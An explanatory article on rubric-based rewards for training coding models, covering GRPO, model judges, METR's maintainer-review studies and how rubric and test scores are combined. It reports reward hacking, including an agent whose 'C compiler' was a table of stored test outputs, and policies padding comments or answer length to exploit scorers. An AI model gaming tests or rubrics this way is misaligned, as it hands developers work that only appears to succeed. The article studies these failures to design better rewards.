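# Rubric-based rewards for teaching coding models good style and engineering judgement

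## How a coding model is trained on rewards

Rubric-based rewards are scores that developers compute from a written list of criteria and use to train an AI model. For coding models, they supplement an older, simpler score based on whether the code passes its tests. A patch (a proposed change to a program) can pass every test and still be hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the project, and a model trained only on test results gets no signal to avoid either problem. Some developers therefore list the qualities of good code, have a language model or a person check each patch against the list, and use the resulting score in training.

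Coding models are trained on rewards through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored higher. How well rubrics work depends in large part on the details of this loop, so it helps to go through one step slowly.

### One training step

In an invented task, a company's billing program charges a late fee on invoices on the day they are due, when it should wait until the next day. The model starts with a short description of the bug and a copy of the repository (all the project's files) in an isolated container.

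The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses the field's usual terms to describe how a coding model is trained. The model acts as a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next output given everything that has happened so far. For example, it opens a file, gets the contents back, searches for a function, edits a line, and runs a command. One complete attempt, from the first action to the final state of the code, is a *rollout*. The policy samples its actions with some randomness, so several rollouts on the same task end in different patches.

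A script then runs tests on each finished patch, often including tests the model had no access to. In the simplest setup, a patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. This is a *verifiable reward*, meaning one computed by a deterministic check.

In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 16 tasks from a pool of 4,518 at each training step and ran eight initial rollouts on each task, giving 128 patches to score before each model update. Ordinary training of this kind, the baseline for their own method, raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that a small open model solved at the first attempt from 27.9% to 38.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark of 500 repository issues after finding that frontier models could reproduce some reference patches from memory, but that problem affects a comparison of one small model before and after training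 less.

### The group advantage

The update depends on how a rollout compares with the others on the same task. The most common way of making the comparison is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average instead:

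*advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose two of eight rollouts fix the late-fee bug. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training makes the outputs in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the other six less likely. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

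| Rollouts that pass, of 8 | Pass / fail, mean subtracted | Pass / fail, also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no update |

Every token (word fragment) that the model generated in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. If a successful rollout also rewrote a neighbouring file for no reason, the update reinforces the rewrite along with the fix. A test reward discourages such rewrites only if they tend to break something.

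When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, as in the last row, no patch scores above the group average, so the model learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the spread of rewards within the group drives the update, regardless of how many rollouts were wrong. Groups with no spread can remove much of the training signal. In the runs that *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) analyses, which also used eight rollouts, easy prompts produced a usable update on an average of 5.26 steps per run, and a harder group on only 2.14.

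Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that the division gives extra weight to tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a 7–1 split, where dividing by the small standard deviation inflates the advantages. In the table, division roughly triples the advantages for that group but only doubles them for an even split. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight, 1/√(p(1−p)) for a task with success rate p, and argues that the extra weight is not accidental. The objective has the same endpoint with or without the division, which is that every task is solved, but the division changes which tasks training emphasizes along the way.

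Cursor's reason for leaving out the division is probably the more important one for code quality. If all eight rollouts pass and a style score gives seven of them 1.00 and one 0.99, subtracting the mean gives the weaker patch an advantage of about −0.009. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that into −2.65, so a 0.01 difference in style would be penalized exactly as much as the lone failure in the 7–1 group.

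### What counts as good code

Verifiable rewards come from fixed rules, which, as Liu and colleagues note, do not lose accuracy as training changes the model. A learned scorer, by contrast, is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on. But a fixed rule can still be wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using models to look for training tasks whose instructions allowed several reasonable implementations but whose tests accepted only some of them. Rewards from such a task would penalize correct solutions.

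Even fair tests measure only behaviour. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) lists maintainability, security, reliability and performance as qualities that a test-based reward leaves out. Programmers often use the looser word "taste" for the part of this that requires judgement. Taste usually breaks down into six parts, which the billing program can illustrate.

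Readability is how quickly another programmer can work out what the code does.

```python
if (t - i.d).days > 0 and not i.p: f(i)                              # weaker
if invoice.is_overdue(today) and not invoice.paid: charge_fee(invoice)  # better
```

Local conventions are the coding practices of a particular project. For example, printing a message is fine in general, but not in a project where every other file writes to a structured log.

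```python
print("late fee charged", invoice.id)                  # weaker
log.info("late_fee_charged", invoice_id=invoice.id)    # better
```

A project of any size already has functions for common jobs, and reusing them saves maintainers from having to keep two versions in step.

```python
late = (today - datetime.strptime(invoice.due, "%Y-%m-%d").date()).days  # weaker
late = days_between(parse_date(invoice.due), today)                      # better
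```

A patch has limited scope if it changes only what the task requires. Reviewers can see this in the patch's summary before they read the code.

```text
14 files changed, 380 lines added, 212 removed    (weaker)
1 file changed, 2 lines added, 1 removed          (better)
```

With sound design, the code puts a rule where it belongs, so that the next case does not need another patch.

```python
if customer.name == "Acme Ltd": fee = 0            # weaker
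if customer.contract.waives_late_fees: fee = 0     # better
```

Useful tests fail when the behaviour is wrong. The weaker test here would have passed before anyone fixed the bug.

```python
assert late_fee(invoice_due_today) is not None     # weaker
assert late_fee(invoice_due_today) == 0            # better
```

Code quality can also be divided in other ways. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found 16 recurring themes in the differences between pairs of code samples, including clarity, modularity and error handling, and matched 11 of them to established software engineering criteria. It also shows that these qualities can conflict. In one case, two models completed a function on stock prices, one setting its starting value explicitly and the other writing more minimal code. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of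 the eight model judges preferred the minimal one, and neither choice looks like a mistake.

### Rubrics, criteria and judges

A *rubric* is a written list of expectations like these, called criteria and often weighted, that is used to score an output. Each *criterion* is usually either met or not met. For the billing bug, one might be "the patch computes days late with the existing `days_between` function". A language model or person, called the *judge*, decides whether the patch meets each criterion, and a formula, typically a weighted sum, turns the verdicts into a reward.

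*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of such rubrics, though it uses them to test models rather than train them. Scale AI, the data company behind the paper, had professional engineers write the tasks and their rubrics. Refactoring tasks, in which the model must restructure code without changing what it does, have 17.4 criteria on average, alongside 18 tests. The criteria include whether the patch removes duplication and whether it deletes old definitions and imports that are no longer used. The judge, a language model, answers yes or no to each criterion. It is told not to form its own opinion of the patch or of whether the criterion is desirable, so the rubric reflects the engineers' taste and the judge only checks the patch against it.

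People could hardly check every patch at the scale of training. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per patch, the 128 patches in one of Liufu and colleagues' training steps would take 21 hours, and 70 steps would take about 1,500. Reviewers can't do this work in advance either, because the patches don't exist until the current version of the model writes them. But an expert can write the criteria once per task, and the judge can apply them to every rollout on that task throughout training. It therefore makes sense to use scarce human time on the criteria. *SWE Atlas* had three experts audit each task and dropped any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive.

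Model judges are cheap by comparison, but their cost depends on how much they have to read. Scoring against k criteria costs roughly k times as much as producing a single score, as the blogger colored-dye notes in *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*. With 17 criteria, 128 patches need about 2,200 verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) puts language-model judges at $0.37 to $4.11 per thousand verdicts, so the whole step would cost less than $10. However, those judges read mostly short material, such as essays and dialogues. *PaperBench* (2025), whose judge graded attempts to replicate entire AI research papers, estimated $66 per submission, or about $10 for a version that looked only at the code. At $10 a patch, the same step would cost $1,280. The cost of judging repository patches probably falls somewhere between these figures. *PaperBench* still found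 its judge much cheaper and faster than hiring an expert.

A judge's consistency depends heavily on the question it has to answer, and it is good when the criteria are narrow. Raghavendra and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on 200 criteria and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they ran one judge five times on the same answers to questions about codebases, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of criteria.

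Automated judges were less dependable in a study that gave them no criteria. Mittal and colleagues asked 13 judges which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred, and the best did only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance. Many judges changed their answer when the two pieces swapped places. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the developer in 68% of the cases where it chose the same code in both orders, but in only 56% of all cases. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the gap in their results fits the idea that specific questions make judges dependable.

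Even a specific rubric question may be hard to grade reliably if it asks about something subjective. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of model-written explanations of program failures, model and human labels agreed 74% to 88% of the time on whether an explanation got the cause right and helped with a fix. They agreed only about 58% of the time on whether it was brief enough, and the human raters also disagreed more with each other on that question. This is a concern for rubrics about taste, because several parts of taste are more like brevity than causation. Human judgments of code also vary. In a small check of 30 examples by Mittal and colleagues, the majority of human annotators sided with the original developer on 83% of completions but only 67% of edits.

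A judge can be repeatable without being accurate. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) measures repeatability by giving a judge the same code and rubric in two separate sessions and comparing the verdicts. A judge that always overrates long comments would do perfectly on that test. In training, such a judge could be worse than an erratic one, because the same error would affect every rollout and the policy could learn to exploit it.

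### The older alternative: preference-trained reward models

Before rubrics came into wide use, developers who wanted to reward qualities that no test could check usually trained a *reward model*. People picked the better output from each of many pairs, and a network learned from their choices to score new outputs. Developers then trained the policy to earn higher scores. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, scored 64 answers per question with a trained reward model.

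A reward model trained on human comparisons gives each patch a single score without reasons. If it rates one patch at 0.62 and another at 0.48, a developer cannot tell whether naming, length or something irrelevant made the difference. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, by cameronrwolfe, adds that reward models can base their scores on artefacts such as length and formatting, and that a change in standards may require a new round of human comparisons. With a rubric, the developer can see which criteria a patch failed and rewrite any that work badly. Preferences have the advantage that people can choose the better patch without being able to say why, while a rubric includes only what somebody managed to write down. In practice, the two reward models that Mittal and colleagues tried captured little of this unstated judgement, predicting developers' choices between 46% and 61% of the time, where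 guessing would give 50%.

Training against any of these scores risks reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving, or while damaging, what its designers wanted it to measure. A model hacks a test reward if it hard-codes the answers its tests expect, and it hacks a rubric if it adds uninformative comments because a criterion gives credit for documentation.

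## What maintainers reject in code that passes its tests

Tests leave out much of what makes code good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's main codebase, would reject code that passes its tests. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from Python projects that SWE-bench Verified draws on: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (patches submitted for merging). Even after an allowance for strict reviewing, they would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

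The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a check on the tests.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written it. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they could not run tests or style checks and were to ignore missing tests. METR made the second exception, which favoured the models, because the agents had no proper instructions to write tests.

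### Allowing for strict reviewers

A maintainer may reject a patch that a colleague would have accepted. To estimate how often this happens, METR mixed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, in with the models' patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

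On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores. Both scores are shares of all tasks attempted, so the gap is different from the share of passing patches that maintainers rejected. For example, using round numbers close to the study's averages, suppose a model passes the tests on 56 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 21 of those 56 patches. The raw gap is 35 points, and the maintainers rejected 63% of the passing patches. Dividing 21 by 0.68 gives an adjusted 31 acceptances, which reduces the gap to 25 points and the rejection rate to 45%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports a rejection rate of half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the raw numbers. METR's "roughly half" is the adjusted figure.

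The division assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad ones, the true share of mergeable AI patches is lower than the adjusted score. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap in the example between 18 and 30 points. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

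A second measure suggests that fussiness over small details does not explain the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or METR happened to recruit a stricter reviewer.

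### The reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, except for some that had no documented reason. *Core functionality* meant that the patch did not correctly fix the issue or had bugs. *Breaks other code* meant that it broke unrelated code. *Code quality* covered verbose code, poor style and departures from the project's standards.

Only the code-quality category is about taste, and it accounts for only part of the gap. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that damage to other code was rarely the reason. He also considers style complaints partly a matter of the maintainer's opinion. That is fair for some of them, but the category also includes breaches of project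 standards, which a second reviewer could often confirm. It also leaves out badly written patches whose main fault was a serious bug.

The mix of reasons for rejecting passing patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

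The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most relevant to training, because a reward based only on these tests would have treated the two models as near equals. They produced 61 and 63 passing patches, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR also estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, each model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimates were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when success meant passing the tests, but 2 and 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. These estimates are imprecise because the benchmark's tasks are too similar in length.

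### An earlier study with fuller reviews

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 covers fewer patches but records every kind of fault in each one, including missing tests and documentation. METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

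| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Linting, formatting or typing | 3 | 8 |
| Other code quality | 2 | 7 |

Faults other than those in core functionality were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. Four passing patches are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign in the counts that patches with correct behaviour were better in other ways. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on these tasks.

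One of the passing patches added a function that slices text without splitting characters such as emoji. The function worked, but the agent had written its own code for counting characters instead of using the project's existing function, and had added unnecessary type checks. The tests and documentation were also inadequate. The reviewers estimated that the repairs would take 15 minutes. No single fault was hard to fix, but every patch in the sample had at least three of the five kinds of fault.

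### Wrong behaviour that the tests miss

Maintainers can find functional errors in code that passes its tests because the tests try only some of the possible inputs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examines this in patches for Django, a Python web framework. It selects 60 patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stronger set, and 30 that passed both. A manual check found that three of the 30 patches that passed both were wrong on an input that no test tried, while eight of the 60 that failed the stronger set were correct. Most of these eight had failed because a stronger test required a detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function, that the issue never mentioned.

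Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, show how large the problem can become when agents build whole programs. Each of their 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks features one at a time, and can revise its code until the tests pass. The second set stays hidden and checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is a simple subtraction:

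*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed*

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with program size. At the 90th percentile, which tracks the worst cases, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code. The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explains only part of the variation, because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

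In one database, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a query could use. The database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. In a more blatant case, the agent's C compiler was a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests.

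Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits like the table were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts did not work together, and some of those failures may reflect a lack of ability. Adding tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could make the parts work together when the tests checked for this. But for the C compiler, richer tests widened the gap by 25 points.

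*SpecBench* measures only what programs do, so it provides no evidence about taste. But it weakens the case for using a quality reward to address every rejected patch. If a maintainer rejects a patch because it gives wrong answers, a better test is often the more direct remedy, and a style score could raise the reward for well-presented code that does not work.

### The state of SWE-bench Verified

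The benchmark's tests also reject correct code, and more often than researchers once thought. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and with this many faulty tests, some of the remaining failures are weak evidence of what the models can do.

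Newer benchmarks of this kind have the problem too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, so faulty tests could have exaggerated the gap it reported. METR checked this assumption with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results, though the true rate could be higher because METR had not chosen the patches at random. The assumption does not affect how often maintainers rejected patches that passed.

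### Whether the findings justify a quality reward

Although maintainers reject code for its quality, METR does not conclude that developers should reward quality in training. It does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It also does not treat the study as a fair comparison with human developers, because the models had one attempt, while human developers can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it.

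The August 2025 study suggests that instructions in the prompt were not always enough to produce mergeable code, at least with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If they had been, there would be less reason to train with a new reward. METR told the agent to run any linting steps the project provided, yet 11 of the 15 patches still had linting, formatting or typing problems. METR thought that prompts with project-specific examples might do better, and left open whether model judges could provide a useful training signal for qualities that tests cannot check.

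The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The newest one in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and it is unclear how quickly quality was improving at the time. METR found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this weak evidence. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that a flat line predicts the acceptance rates better than a rising one. Five models are too few to establish either trend. Commenters on the post's LessWrong version objected that the sample mixed flagship and mid-range models and left out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many of them considered a clear improvement.

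No published study has repeated the maintainer reviews with 2026 models, and METR's *Notes* listed no follow-up as of mid-November 2026. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) describes the nearest substitute, a natural experiment. A US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five upgrades to newer Claude models brought no significant increase either.

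These results don't directly support METR, because they mostly measure whether developers merge their own pull requests. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, usually within half an hour of opening them. Around the upgrades, developers were already merging about 94% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. Hua shows that benchmark scores can improve without changing how much people merge, but not whether an independent maintainer would have accepted the code.

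Even an independent maintainer's approval is an imperfect target for training. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. Past merge rates and track record were also better predictors of whether a patch would be merged than any group of features describing its content. A model rewarded for merges could earn credit for patches that don't achieve their stated purpose.

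Maintainers also disagree about which patches to merge. In METR's study, they rejected 32% of human patches that their own projects had accepted, and a reward based on their yes-or-no decisions would train the model on that inconsistency. Their ratings of progress were more consistent, averaging about 90% for the same patches. This suggests that maintainers agree more about how good a patch is than about whether it is good enough to merge. A rubric can use that agreement by scoring particular qualities separately. FrontierCode, a benchmark built in response to these findings, takes this approach with criteria written by maintainers.

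## Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric produces one verdict per criterion, but training needs a single number for each rollout. The formula that combines the verdicts determines which faults a model can offset by doing well on other criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of combining them that later work often uses. The paper tested the method on medical and scientific questions, so its results are not direct evidence about code style.

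### A rubric for each question

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, half medical and half scientific. The model received the question and a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's knowledge, and had to write 7 to 20 criteria. It wrote 7.5 on average. Each criterion had to be clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up.

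The model also put each criterion into one of four categories. *Essential* criteria cover facts an answer needs to be valid, *important* ones cover reasoning and completeness, *optional* ones cover helpful extras, and *pitfall* criteria cover common mistakes.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table lists the seven criteria in shortened form, with the weight each category had in the experiments.

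| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
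| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

### Explicit aggregation

In *explicit aggregation*, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts:

*reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria*

The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with twenty criteria does not count for more than a question with seven.

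The weights in the example add up to 5.3. Suppose one answer meets every criterion except that it recommends 400 mEq instead of 150. Its reward is 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81. A second answer gives only the right formula and the right dose, so its reward is 2.0 ÷ 5.3, or 0.38. Training would favour the answer with the wrong dose, even though the dose is an essential criterion in the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a route to reward hacking, because a policy can recover the reward it loses on a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative it compares is to group criteria so that they count only if all of them are met. Grouping the two essential criteria in the example would cut the first answer's reward to 0.62, which is still well above 0.38. A veto is stricter. In the Rubric Anchors training system that cameronrwolfe describes,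 failing a critical dimension can cancel the reward from all the others, much as a blocker does in FrontierCode.

Pitfall criteria need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. But the pitfall in their published bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that took this literally would credit an answer for leaving out the risks.

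### Implicit aggregation

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the categories, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Training then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This requires no numerical weights, and the judge can give a low rating to any answer with the wrong dose. It also needs only one judgement per answer, whereas explicit aggregation would need seven for the bicarbonate question.

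When the judge gives a single overall score, a developer can no longer see which criterion lowered it. The judge also has to answer one broad question instead of several narrow ones, and model judges have been most consistent on narrow questions.

### The medical and science experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps with GRPO. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. For comparison, they trained the same model with three simpler rewards. In Direct-Likert, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In Reference-Likert, it also saw the reference answer. The third used the same four generic criteria for every question: correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness.

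In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method beat Direct-Likert by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench scores answers in 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. The generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic criteria missing what a particular question required.

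The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but easier to trust, because each question has a fixed correct answer. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the finished models, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's scoring biases.

A follow-up experiment helps separate the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, with implicit aggregation for the rubric versions.

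| HealthBench score after training | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

A rubric alone added 8.1 points and a reference answer alone added 7.8. Using both added 12.0, so their gains partly overlap. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than Reference-Likert, but the margin in this test was 0.3 points. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8%, about the same as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers.

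The weights mattered less than one might expect. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, against 37.2% for the full rubric, but removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. The paper suggests this is because a model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make. Ambiguous wording like that in the bicarbonate example may also have contributed. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

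Rubrics helped most with the weakest judge. When Qwen-7B-Instruct supplied the rewards, the rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points.

None of these experiments involved code. The policy wrote short answers to self-contained questions, whereas a coding agent edits many files, and grading its work requires understanding the surrounding project. The weak results for generic criteria suggest that "the code is readable" would be a worse criterion than "the patch uses the existing `days_between` function", but that is an extrapolation. For a bug that somebody has already fixed, the merged human patch could serve as the reference answer.

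### A later test of the two methods

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares explicit and implicit aggregation on a larger medical model. After 200 training steps, explicit aggregation was ahead on raw scores, the reverse of what Gunjal and colleagues had found. But the model trained with it had also grown to write answers about twice as long as those of the model trained with implicit aggregation. When the scores were adjusted for length, explicit aggregation fell far behind.

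| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, raw score | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw score | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |

NAVER's team suggests that a judge giving an overall score stops raising it once further points make little difference, while a summed score keeps rising with each extra criterion met. The team trained most configurations only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap on HealthBench Hard is too large to dismiss easily.

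If the same thing happened with code, explicit aggregation would encourage bigger patches. A model could earn points for extra comments, checks and tests, and maintainers would have more to read. A criterion limiting patch size would discourage this, but it would be only one of many items in the sum.

### Adding the rubric score to the test result

Code usually comes with tests, so a developer has to decide how to combine the rubric score with the test result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than either alone. However, that work used verifiable rewards for closed-form problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, whereas a patch needs both kinds of reward at once.

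Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion. With their weights, though, it would be a mistake to add "passes the tests" to the rubric as an essential criterion. Two style criteria rated "important" together weigh 1.4, more than one essential criterion, so a broken patch that met two more of them than a working patch would get the higher reward.

The trade-off is easier to see if the two scores stay separate. Let *T* be 1 if a patch passes all its tests and 0 if it does not, and let *q* be its rubric score, between 0 and 1. The *additive reward* is

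*R = T + λq*

where λ (lambda) sets how much the rubric counts. Putting the tests into a rubric with ten important style criteria would be equivalent to setting λ to 7, apart from a constant scale.

Suppose four rollouts try to fix the late-fee bug. Rollout C is the best written but still charges the fee a day early. Rollout B fixes the bug with clumsy, duplicated code. The last column shows the gated reward, an alternative to the sum.

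| Rollout | T | q | T + 0.5q | T + 2q | T(1 + 2q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With λ = 0.5, the elegant but broken patch C comes last. With λ = 2, it scores 2.0 and beats patch B, which is clumsy but works and scores 1.8. The group average is 2.2, so B's advantage is −0.4 and C's is −0.2. Training would therefore discourage B more strongly than C.

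A failing patch scores λ times its *q*, and a passing patch scores 1 plus λ times its own. The failing patch therefore comes out ahead only if

*λ × (q of the failing patch − q of the passing patch) > 1*

A failing patch can overtake a passing one only if λ is greater than 1, because their rubric scores can differ by at most 1. At λ = 2, the failing patch must lead by more than 0.5 on the rubric. C leads B by 0.6 but leads D by only 0.4, so it overtakes B but not D.

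*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses an additive reward with adjustable weights. The reward's terms include unit-test results and the output of a linter, a program that flags style problems and likely errors.

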